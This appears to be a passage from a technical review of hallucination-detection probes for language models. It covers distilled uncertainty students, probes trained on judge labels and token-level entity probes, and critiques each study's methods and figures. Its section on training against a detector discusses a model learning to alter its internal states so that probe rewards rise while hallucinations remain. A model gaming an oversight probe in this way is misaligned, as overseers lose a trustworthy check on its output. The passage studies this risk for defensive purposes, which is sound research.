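On TriviaQA, the student had a higher AUROC than teacher dispersion for four of the seven models, although it used no sampled answers at test time. It also had a higher area under the precision-recall curve for all seven, a measure that increases when fewer of the highest-ranked warnings are false alarms. On MMLU, it had the higher AUROC for only one model.

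A student can improve on its teacher because the teacher's measurement is noisy. Suppose a model gives a different answer 5% of the time. The chance that this answer appears in none of 32 samples is 0.95³², or about 19%, and with ten samples it is 60%. In those cases the measured dispersion is close to zero, as it would be if the model always gave the same answer. The student has to fit thousands of prompts with one smooth function, so prompts with similar hidden states get similar scores and some of the sampling noise averages out.

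Semantic entropy has the same problem. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares estimates from 5 to 100 samples with a reference value and finds that the usual sample sizes give underestimates. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes a correction for small samples, puts the typical number of samples at about ten. Underestimation harms AUROC by making some questions tie at zero by chance, since AUROC depends only on how questions are ranked.

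Smoothing helps less with errors that a model repeats every time, and these are not rare. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the hallucinations on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly came with high certainty, depending on the model and the certainty measure.

The student's average lead on TriviaQA is only 0.9 points, and it looks fragile for two reasons. First, the student leads only at 16 dimensions. At 128, the teacher scores 0.757 and the student 0.703, because the student has to learn a more complicated density from the same 4,000 prompts. Second, the published scores come from the best student configuration for each language model. For the three models where Phillips and colleagues report an average over 16 configurations, the average is 2.5 to 3.9 points lower than the best.

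### Why some models are harder to distil

Phillips and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the student's entropy and the teacher's dispersion on 1,000 test prompts. Average fidelity across configurations was 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B, and some Qwen3 4B students were close to zero. Students with higher fidelity usually detected hallucinations better (correlation of 0.65 across models and configurations), so they advise operators to check fidelity on held-out prompts before relying on a student.

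Larger students did not help, with an average AUROC of 0.662 for networks 128 units wide and 0.649 for those 1,024 wide. The number of Gaussians also mattered little. The average was 0.648 with one and 0.666 with ten, and the best student for Ministral 8B used only one. Most of the information useful for ranking questions by risk is therefore in the overall spread, which a simpler student could predict.

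Phillips and colleagues conclude that the information available in the prompt's hidden state limits the student, but their results for Qwen3 4B suggest that this is not the full explanation. A semantic entropy probe applied at the end of the prompt scored 0.783 for that model, above the seven-model average, so its hidden states carry information about how much its answers vary. The student may instead have had trouble learning a 16-dimensional density from 4,000 examples. The results of giving it hidden states from several layers are consistent with this. AUROC rose by up to 1.8 points for Ministral 8B and Llama 3.2 3B but fell by 1.9 to 3.2 points for Qwen3 4B, which the group attributes to overfitting.

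The group also trained students for three models on one question set and tested them on the other. Students moved from MMLU to TriviaQA scored 0.04 lower on average than students trained on the target set, and those moved in the other direction scored 0.05 lower. The second loss is serious because even students trained on MMLU reached only about 0.64 there, and the transferred students scored 0.57 to 0.60.

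### Scoring a particular answer

Because the student learns a full density, it can score any proposed answer. The operator embeds the answer as z′ and computes log q(z′ | h), which is low if the answer lies far from where the student predicts the model's answers will be.

Phillips and colleagues first used this method to separate a model's real answers from answers to other, randomly chosen questions. AUROC was above 0.94 in 12 of 14 combinations of model and question set. The other two, both with Gemma 3 4B, were 0.895 and 0.923. On a question set the student had not trained on, scores fell to between 0.75 and 0.84. The group suggests using the method to catch saved answers that have been tampered with, or irrelevant documents fetched by a search system.

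A random answer is usually about a different subject, so this is an easy test. The paper doesn't compare the student with a simple measure of similarity between question and answer, which would need only text. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.62 when the same score was used to separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The student learned only which kinds of answers the model tends to give, and these include its wrong answers.

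Ranking multiple-choice options is harder than spotting mismatches, because all four options are plausible. The student, which had trained only on free-form answers, picked the option with the highest density and was right 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 36% for Ministral 8B, close to the 40% the model achieved when answering freely, but only 31% for Qwen3 4B, which achieved 55%. The density therefore reflects some of the information in a model, but asking the model is a better way to get an answer.

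### Training rollouts as distillation data

Sampling 32 answers to each of thousands of prompts takes a lot of compute with a very large model, but Phillips and colleagues observe that developers often produce such data anyway during reinforcement learning. In this training, the model generates attempts at each prompt, called rollouts, and the developer rewards the good ones. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for every prompt and compares their rewards. A developer who stores the rollouts and the matching hidden states can train a student with little extra compute.

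This favours whoever trains the model, because even an outsider with the weights has to generate the samples again.

Old rollouts don't perfectly match the model's current behaviour, because the model changes during training. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) updated a confidence probe alongside the model so that the probe kept matching its current behaviour.

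Many rollouts also contain long reasoning, which makes the outcome harder to predict from the prompt. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, on mathematics problems. As effort went from low to high, accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC of a linear probe at the end of the prompt fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, but it did worse than the linear probe on the related task of predicting the share of attempts that would succeed.

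Reusing rollouts also weakens one of the main arguments for the Gaussian student, that it needs no correctness labels. When the reward comes from checking each answer against a known solution, as in the version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues describe, every rollout is already marked right or wrong. The share of wrong answers in each group is the training target that Miftakhova and Zaytsev found most effective. On SQuAD, it improved their probes by 0.5 to 4.8 points over labels from a single answer. A developer with marked rollouts can therefore train an accuracy probe on the same data, and would need the student's density only to score individual answers.

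## A probe trained on an automatic judge's labels

Semantic entropy probes and Gaussian students tend to miss errors that a model repeats every time, but an outside check can catch them. For example, if a passage dates a battle to 1415 and the model always answers 1451, comparing the answer with the passage exposes the mistake. Salehmohamed and colleagues distilled this kind of check into probes on Llama-2-7B. They call their method weak supervision, meaning that software supplies the training labels instead of people.

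The questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark that pairs each question with a Wikipedia paragraph. Llama-2-7B answered each question once, using greedy decoding. An answer counted as a hallucination if the paragraph did not support it, so the study measures faithfulness.

### Two sets of labels

The group labelled every answer in two ways. The first was a cascade of cheap rules:

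1. If the answer contains the benchmark's reference answer word for word, it counts as grounded.
2. Otherwise, a small embedding model called MiniLM compares the two, and a similarity of at least 0.72 counts as a match.
3. A list of abstention phrases picks out answers in which the model declined to answer, which is the right response when the paragraph doesn't contain the information.

These rules are fast but crude. "Not Paris but Lyon" contains "Paris" and would pass the first one.

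For the second label, the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, decided whether the passage supported the answer. The probes were trained only on this label. According to the paper's abstract, the probes distil supervision from all three signals (string matching, embedding similarity and the judge), but the first two were used only for comparison.

The two labels differed mostly on answers that resembled the reference but went beyond what the passage supported. Hidden states also varied more among these answers, which the group interprets as a sign that the model was less certain. The borderline answers may also just be more varied as texts. Nobody checked the disputed cases by hand, so the study can't show how often the judge was right.

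### Five probe designs

Each answer has hidden states from 32 layers for up to 96 tokens, which gives up to 3,072 vectors. The five probes differ in how they combine these vectors.

- ProbeMLP pools everything into one summary and passes it to a small neural network.
- LayerWiseMLP handles each layer separately and learns how much weight to give it. The deeper layers turned out to carry more of the signal.
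- CrossLayerTransformer lays out the hidden states as one long sequence and applies attention, the operation that transformers use to mix information between positions.
- HierarchicalTransformer applies attention in stages instead of all at once, which takes about half as long.
- CrossLayerAttentionTransformerV2 uses several learned queries to extract information from the layers, and learned gates to control how much of each result to keep.

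The group trained the probes on a pool of 10,500 answers and tested them on 5,000 others. F1 in the table combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. The last column gives the time to score one answer after the model has written it.

| Probe | AUROC, test set | AUROC, training pool | F1, test set | Accuracy, test set | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
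| ProbeMLP | 0.744 | 0.953 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 1.3 |
| LayerWiseMLP | 0.807 | 0.866 | 0.603 | 0.751 | 1.6 |
| CrossLayerTransformer | 0.849 | 0.926 | 0.648 | 0.774 | 6.7 |
| HierarchicalTransformer | 0.858 | 0.895 | 0.664 | 0.804 | 3.6 |
| CrossLayerAttentionTransformerV2 | 0.829 | 0.919 | 0.624 | 0.782 | 4.8 |

The hierarchical probe came first on the test set, but the flat transformer slightly outscored it in five-fold cross-validation on the training pool, 0.852 to 0.849. The data don't show which design is better.

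A detector that never raised a warning might match the hierarchical probe's 80% accuracy. If the published accuracy and F1 use the same threshold, then among 1,000 answers the probe gives about 194 correct warnings and makes about 196 mistakes, including both false alarms and misses. Between 194 and 390 of the answers are therefore hallucinations, so a detector that never raised a warning would be right on 61% to 81% of them all.

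The probes' scores also shouldn't be read as probabilities. To compensate for hallucinations being rarer, training multiplies their part of the loss by N₀/N₁, the number of grounded answers divided by the number of hallucinated ones. If a quarter of the answers are hallucinated, this weight is 3, and a probe that fits its weighted training data perfectly gives a score of 0.5 to an answer whose real risk is 25%. On the same 50 answers, the probes' average scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.55. An operator would have to recalibrate the scores before showing them as percentages.

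The paper contains some errors. It describes the dataset as 15,000 answers, although 10,500 and 5,000 add up to 15,500. In a table comparing the best probe with simple text-similarity scores, the probe's figures are shifted by one column, so its area under the precision-recall curve (0.706) is listed as its F1 and its F1 (0.664) is listed as its accuracy. The paper also reports the same AUROC for the hierarchical probe, 0.8577, on both a validation split and the test set. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, but the cross-validation average of 0.849 suggests that the true figure is close to the reported one.

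The similarity scores themselves had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.42, worse than guessing. The ranking was probably backwards, since an answer that resembles the reference is less likely to be a hallucination. Reversing it would give 0.58 to 0.59, still far below any of the probes.

### What the extra storage bought

At two bytes per number, the hidden states for one answer take up

32 layers × 96 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 25.2 MB

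and 15,500 answers take up about 390 GB. The group saved them in files of 500 answers, each of which comes to nearly 13 GB. A single hidden state per answer would take only 127 MB for the whole dataset. Part of the larger figure is empty space, because answers shorter than 96 tokens are padded with zeros.

The hierarchical probe scored 11 points of AUROC higher than the pooled one, but this gap may overstate the benefit of this storage. The pooled probe scored 0.953 on its training pool and 0.744 on new answers, by far the largest drop of the five, so it had memorised much of its training data. A simpler or more strongly regularised probe might have done better on new answers with the same pooled input.

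Mean pooling can also hide evidence. If a hallucination affects the hidden states of only two tokens out of 96, averaging shrinks its contribution by a factor of 48. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, avoid this with a detector that computes a set of features for every token and keeps the largest value of each. It uses only one layer, so storing the hidden states for 96 tokens of Llama-2-7B would take 0.8 MB per answer, or 12 GB for the full dataset. Salehmohamed and colleagues didn't test such a probe, or one that uses a single well-chosen hidden state, so the benefit of storing all 32 layers remains unclear.

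They also didn't rerun any earlier probing method on their data. One of these methods, from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), already used activations from across the whole network. Scores from other studies can't replace this comparison, because they depend too much on the model. When Fujikawa and Sato ran three earlier probes on SQuAD answers with shared labels, the scores were 0.76 to 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 to 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, with the semantic entropy probe last on both models. An AUROC of 0.858 on Llama-2-7B could be better or worse than what an older probe that needs much less compute would achieve on the same answers.

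### How much computation the probe saves

Llama-2-7B took 4.3 seconds on average to generate an answer, and the slowest probe added 6.7 milliseconds, or about 0.15%. These timings come from 50 answers on one A100 GPU. The probe's memory use is more noticeable, since a server generating 100 answers at once would have to hold 2.5 GB of hidden states for it.

The more relevant comparison is with the judge that the probe replaces. Unlike semantic entropy, a judge needs no extra answers. It only has to read the passage and the answer, which a transformer does in parallel, and then write a short verdict. Suppose this takes a fraction j of the computation needed to write an answer. Each of the Q training examples costs 1 + j, each later query saves j, and the probe has repaid its training after

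N = Q(1 + j) / j

queries. With Q = 10,500 and j = 0.1, N is 115,500, which is 11 times the number of training examples. For a semantic entropy probe, the figure was 1.1 times. An operator who labels answers that users had already requested pays only for the judging and breaks even after 10,500 queries.

As with semantic entropy, distillation raises the level of access required: the judge can check a closed model's answers, but the probe can't.

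### Answerability as a shortcut

Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 can't be answered from the accompanying paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added to the original benchmark more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers had written to look like answerable ones. Unanswerable questions make up half of the development set (5,945 of 11,873).

Any substantive answer to an unanswerable question is unsupported by the passage, so a probe could do well by detecting that the passage lacks the answer, without detecting anything about what the model wrote. Suppose half the questions are unanswerable, and the model hallucinates on 60% of those and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 questions, there are 350 hallucinations, 300 of them on unanswerable questions. A detector that used only whether each question was answerable would flag 86% of the hallucinations and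 clear 69% of the grounded answers, for an AUROC of 0.77, which is higher than the pooled probe's score.

Hidden states carry information about whether a question is answerable. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 800 SQuAD 2.0 questions, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the answer. It identified unanswerable questions with an F1 between 83% and 90% for three models. The same classifier scored 39% to 48% on the first layer, where token representations don't yet include any context, so individual words don't explain the result.

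Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used an even simpler method. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, then measured how far a new hidden state pointed in the resulting direction. On four question sets, this gave F1 scores between 76% and 96% for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B before either model generated any text. The signal appeared in all five models the two groups tested, which did not include Llama-2-7B.

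An answerability detector is still useful to a company whose assistant answers from internal documents, because it can flag questions the documents don't cover. But the detector would raise a false alarm when the model correctly declines to answer, and it would miss the error when the model copies the wrong date from a passage that also contains the right one. It would also need only a single hidden state, which would make most of the 390 GB unnecessary.

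All the published scores combine answerable and unanswerable questions. The simplest way to separate the effects would be to report AUROC on answerable questions alone, where answerability can't help. Another way is to train a control that has no access to the answering model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) did this for other question sets, using a classifier on top of a small text-embedding model that saw only the question. This control predicted Llama-3-8B's errors with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83. For SQuAD 2.0, the control would also need the passage, because the unanswerable questions look normal without it.

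Answer length is a second possible shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone detected errors on SQuAD with an AUROC of 0.69 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Those models answered without the passage, so the figure may not carry over exactly. Still, a probe can very easily detect length from the zeros that pad short answers to 96 tokens.

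### Errors in the judge's labels

Mistral-7B labelled both the training and test sets, so the AUROC of 0.858 measures how well the probe predicts Mistral's labels. It reflects how well the probe detects hallucinations only to the extent that those labels are correct.

The effect on the score depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Random mistakes in the test labels lower the measured AUROC, because no detector can predict them, so the probe's real performance could be better than it looks. Systematic mistakes can raise the measured AUROC. If the judge tends to approve any answer that repeats a name from the passage, the probe can learn to do the same, and the test labels will count those errors as correct.

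A language model is more likely to make systematic mistakes than random ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that label errors that depend on the content of the example hurt trained detectors significantly more than random errors. The training method for Llama-2-7B's probes doesn't address this. Its label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.975 and 0.025 to make the probe less confident, but it treats every label as equally doubtful.

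Stronger judges than Mistral-7B also make mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* compared GPT-4o-mini with human annotators on 200 answers and found that 26% of the answers the model marked wrong were acceptable. That figure overstates the model's usual error rate, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which it disagreed with a word-overlap measure. Fujikawa and Sato found that GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels 95.3% of the time, although it had reference answers to compare against. Salehmohamed and colleagues list bias in the judge among their limitations and suggest human review as future work. A few hundred human labels on the existing test set, half of them for answerable questions, would show how much of the 0.858 comes from the judge's biases and how much from answerability.

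## Probes that flag invented names, dates and citations

Mistral-7B could check Llama-2-7B's answers because each question came with a source passage. A chatbot's longer answers usually have no such passage, and one answer can mix dozens of correct details with a few invented ones. A reader could not tell from a single score which details to distrust. Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score every token as the model writes it, so that an interface could highlight a made-up citation as it appears. Their labels come from web searches, so the study measures factuality.

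The probes target entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations). Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues had already labelled hallucinations entity by entity in *HalluEntity*, a 2025 dataset for testing uncertainty-based detectors. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a practical reason for targeting entities. They have clear boundaries, so a detector can check them immediately, whereas a whole claim often can't be extracted until the sentence is finished.

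### Labelling entities with web search

The prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of questions that call for long factual answers, and LongFact++, an extension about ten times larger. Obeso and colleagues built LongFact++ because the original prompts often led to vague answers with little to check. Most of its prompts are questions about 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest ask for biographies, research summaries with references, and the facts of landmark US court cases. The researchers left out obscure cases because models often refused to discuss them.

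Each model answered its prompts in up to 2,048 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. To count as supported, an entity had to be both real and correct in context, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery would not qualify. The median entity was five tokens long. Claude often marked a longer phrase when real things were wrongly connected, as in "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy exists but the election may not have happened.

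Claude occasionally labelled phrases that the answer didn't contain. The group discarded any phrase that did not match the answer word for word.

Labelling one answer cost about $0.70. The training data included 8,000 long answers from each of two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and 2,000 from each of three others, so labelling them all cost roughly $15,400. The group also trained the main models' probes on 3,000 short trivia answers, which it could grade with an answer key. It released its datasets. Labels on one model's answers can also be used to train a probe on another model.

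### How label errors limit training and measurement

The 84% agreement between Claude's labels and a human checker's was measured on only 50 entities, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. For a larger audit, the group had a language model rephrase Wikipedia text as conversation and then plant 904 known errors in 100 of these texts. Claude flagged 729 of the errors (80.6%), but it also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from the unaltered parts.

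Claude correctly labelled every planted error it extracted, so the only ones it missed were those it didn't extract. In training, the tokens in those missed errors count as ordinary text, which teaches the probe to give some inventions a low score. The group reduces this effect by giving tokens outside the labelled entities much less weight. The evaluation scores only extracted entities, so a recall of 72% means that the probe caught 72% of the hallucinations Claude found. If Claude found 80.6% of all hallucinations and the probe caught none of the rest, the true recall would be 58%.

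False flags lower the measured AUROC if they are random, as with Mistral's labels. A result proved by Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, gives the size of the effect:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (π − π′)(true AUROC − 0.5)

Here π is the share of entities labelled hallucinated that really are, and π′ is the share labelled supported that are hallucinated. Suppose Claude extracts 1,000 entities, of which 250 are hallucinated. At the audit's error rates, it labels all 250 as hallucinated, along with 119 of the 750 correct ones. Then π is 0.68, π′ is 0, and even a perfect detector would score only 0.84 against these labels.

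The LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.90 on LongFact, above this supposed ceiling. One explanation is that Claude makes fewer false flags on ordinary answers than it did in the audit. Another is that more than 40% of the extracted entities were hallucinated, which would raise the ceiling to 0.90. The probe may also have learned systematic mistakes in Claude's labels, which would inflate its score.

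Obeso and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 test answers. The AUROC of the Llama-3.3-70B probe rose slightly, from 0.933 to 0.941, so the probe had not just learned quirks of Claude 4 Sonnet. However, both Claude models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

### Why the loss takes a maximum over each entity

The linear probe gives each token i a score pᵢ based on the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

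Claude's labels cover whole phrases, but the error may be in a single token. Suppose an answer says that someone was "born in 2002" when the year was really 1987. The words "born" and "in" are harmless, and they also appear in thousands of correct sentences. A loss that asks for a high score on all three tokens would give the probe contradictory examples. The group therefore combined per-token terms with a term for the highest score in each labelled phrase:

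L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over labelled phrases s. The weight aᵢ is larger for tokens inside a phrase, and ω sets the balance between the two sums. The function ℓ is −log p for a hallucination (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) otherwise.

If the probe gives "born", "in" and "2002" scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the unweighted per-token losses are 3.00, 3.00 and 0.11. Training on these losses would mostly push up the scores of the harmless words. The maximum term is only 0.11, because the probe already gives the wrong date a high score. For a correct phrase, the same term is small only if every token has a low score. The maximum term suits the task because a single wrong token makes the whole phrase false. The per-token terms are still useful early in training, when the highest-scoring token in a phrase is close to arbitrary.

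Fujikawa and Sato analysed a related choice for detectors that score a whole answer, between taking the maximum over its tokens and averaging them. If only s of the T tokens carry evidence, taking the maximum makes the squared gradient, which measures how strongly an example can change the detector, larger by a factor on the order of (T/s)². With one informative token in 100, that is about 10,000. The proof assumes that uninformative tokens contribute nothing, which won't be exactly true of real hidden states. Consistent with this analysis, the max-pooling detector in their experiments gained more over probes that read one fixed token on LongFact than on short answers.

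### Reading the model or altering it

A linear probe only reads the hidden states, while training a LoRA probe changes them to make errors easier to detect. For Llama-3.1-8B, this training takes under two hours on one H100 GPU.

To limit the side effects on the model's text, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position t, they compared the altered model's next-token probabilities p with the original model's probabilities q, then averaged over the T positions:

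KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log [pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered one gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much the penalty counts in training.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answer to the original's on a set of difficult user requests. MMLU is the collection of exam questions used in the tests of Gaussian students.

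| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, ordinary language-modelling loss added, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a penalty, the LoRA probe seriously damages the model. A KL penalty of λ = 0.5 removes the damage and lowers the detection score by only 0.004. A penalty of λ = 0.01 is too weak, since it left the win rate at 32.5%. The study's main LoRA score for this model, 0.894, matches the versions with little or no penalty, so 0.890 is a fairer estimate for a probe that an operator could use.

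Some of the changes to the text looked useful. When the group attached the probe to the last layer and penalised changes only lightly, the model sometimes gave a wrong name and then added that it couldn't confirm it. In another example, it cited studies on collagen and then wrote in the reference list that it couldn't find them. These are a few selected examples, and the effect appeared only with probes on the last layer.

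### Results on long and short answers

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, and the last column gives the LoRA probe's recall at a 10% false positive rate. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, which contains medical questions, or on MATH, which contains competition mathematics.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Recall, LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
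| LongFact++ | 0.676 | 0.894 | 0.927 | 78% |
| HealthBench | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

Semantic entropy does especially badly on the long answers. The group applied it by cutting the text off just before each entity, sampling ten continuations and measuring how much their meanings differed. A sentence can often continue in several correct ways, so high entropy does not necessarily indicate an error. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because the sampling is repeated for every entity. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* independently supports the use of probes on long text. On models with up to 405 billion weights, its probes performed comparably to methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation.

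Asking the models to check their own answers was not an adequate substitute for probes. The group quoted sentences from each model's answer and asked the model whether each sentence contained a hallucination. This gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models for the task helped only slightly.

The TriviaQA test was unusually easy because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none of them, which removed the borderline cases. On Llama-3.1-8B's trivia answers, the linear probe scored 0.918, lower than the 0.938 for next-token entropy, which requires no training.

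The medical result shows little loss on a new subject, but the task was the same, since Claude labelled entities in those answers too. Mathematics is a bigger change. Solutions have no entities, so each solution's score was its highest token score. Longer solutions have more chances at a high score, and models may write more on problems they find hard, so length could explain part of the result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because next-token entropy, scored the same way, reached only 0.689. On MATH, the LoRA probe's advantage nearly disappeared, and the linear probe had better recall (69% against 65%).

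Probes trained on long answers transferred to short ones much better than the reverse. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B that were trained on LongFact scored less than 0.05 below trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia. The trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below the LongFact-trained ones on long answers, and more trivia data didn't close the gap. A developer who needs a detector for long answers therefore can't avoid the cost of web-search labels by training on questions with an answer key.

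### Stopping before a wrong answer

Because the probe scores every token, a system can interrupt the model during an answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". These experiments used LoRA probes with the KL penalty set to 0.5.

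With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B attempted only 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and the share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Out of 100 questions, that means about 10 correct answers instead of 21, and 9 wrong ones instead of 55. The system removed 83% of the wrong answers but also lost 55% of the correct ones. The other four models lost between 46% and 71% of their correct answers.

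For this model on these questions, the system removed about four wrong answers for each correct one it lost. That could be worthwhile where mistakes are serious, but it depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model answered 90 of 100 easier questions correctly and the probe stopped the same proportions of correct and wrong answers, it would lose 49 correct answers to remove 8 wrong ones. An operator would have to raise the threshold to keep more of the correct answers, which would also let more errors through.

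Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes are not reliable enough for production, citing this loss and the recall of about 70% on long answers. They also note that the probes do not explicitly target reasoning errors or contradictions of a supplied document.

### Correcting errors during generation

Follow-up studies have changed the classifier and the labels. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection with less training time. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a strong model such as GPT-5 to score every token of an answer, so the labels aren't limited to entities.

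A more ambitious use is to have the model correct itself when the probe gives a warning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma-3-12B at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of language models. They used the LongFact++ prompts but had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each entity in the answers twice, keeping a label only if both checks agreed. They labelled about five million entities, of which 65% were supported, 23% were not and 12% remained unclear.

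The system uses one probe to find where each entity begins and ends, and another to estimate how likely the entity is to be hallucinated. When the estimate reaches 0.7, the system prompts Gemma to keep, correct or withdraw the entity. It then inserts any correction or withdrawal into the answer, and Gemma continues from there.

Gemini judged only 15% of the untrained model's attempts to correct an unsupported detail successful, compared with 69% of its withdrawals. Prasad and colleagues therefore trained the model with reinforcement learning, using two more probes to estimate whether a correction or withdrawal had worked. The reward also depended on whether the text was readable and specific, and it could be higher for a successful correction than for a withdrawal, so that the model would not simply withdraw everything.

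Distillation made it affordable to compute the rewards, which cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the same number of judgements from Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

### What reduced the hallucinations

The full system, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, cut hallucinations by 58%. By the study's formula, this corresponds to a fall from about 17.5 per answer to 7.4, counting properly corrected or withdrawn errors as resolved. The reduction has three parts:

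- 10 points came from training, which made the model hallucinate less even with no corrections inserted.
- 35 points came from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer, which became more careful. It also contained about 7% fewer entities, so a small part of this gain came from saying less.
- 13 points came from resolving the flagged errors themselves.

Without reinforcement learning, the model with the same probes and inserted corrections still achieved a reduction of about 31%, over half of the full benefit. Anyone who could read the model's hidden states and control its generation could therefore get this reduction.

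Detection still limited the system's performance. The hallucination probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out entities, but in live use the system caught only 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of its warnings were correct. Training also made the model defer to false alarms. The original model kept 38% of the correct details that the probe flagged, while the trained model kept almost none. There were about 0.9 false alarms per answer, so the system spoiled roughly one correct detail in each, which the 58% figure takes into account.

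In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken correction caused the rest of the answer to go wrong. One answer about a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, ended up with repeated claims that the case was unfamiliar. Gemini also labelled both the training data and the final test, so errors in its labels could have inflated the measured improvement.

### Training against a detector

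Using a probe as a reward can train the model to change its hidden states instead of correcting its claims. The probe's scores would then improve while the hallucinations remain. A LessWrong post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, relays the general warning that optimising against a method for inspecting a model eventually degrades the method.

Prasad and colleagues tried to keep training from changing the hidden states that the reward probes read. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text written by the model being trained. The model being trained can therefore influence the reward only through its text, but it might still learn to write false corrections that the probes happen to rate highly.

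The evidence so far is reassuring. Assessments by Gemini, which played no part in the rewards during this stage, confirmed that successful corrections became more common during training. The reward probes also selected corrections equally well on the trained model's hidden states as on the frozen copy's. But the run lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation could change the result. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire acknowledged in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that such training techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

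## Tests on unfamiliar tasks, domains and languages

Most published scores for hallucination probes come from a single dataset, split into training and test parts. Both parts share a task, prompt style and labelling method, but an operator's real traffic may differ in all three. Researchers call test data that differ from the training data in these ways out-of-distribution. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) defines the general problem as training on one domain and testing on N others. The usual test is the special case where N is 1 and the two domains are the same.

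### A rule that ignores the answer

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested white-box detectors on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied sources. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages, so the benchmark measures faithfulness to the sources. Its three tasks are answering everyday questions, summarising news and describing a business from a structured record. In one business description, Llama-2-7B wrote that a restaurant had free WiFi, although the record marked WiFi as unavailable.

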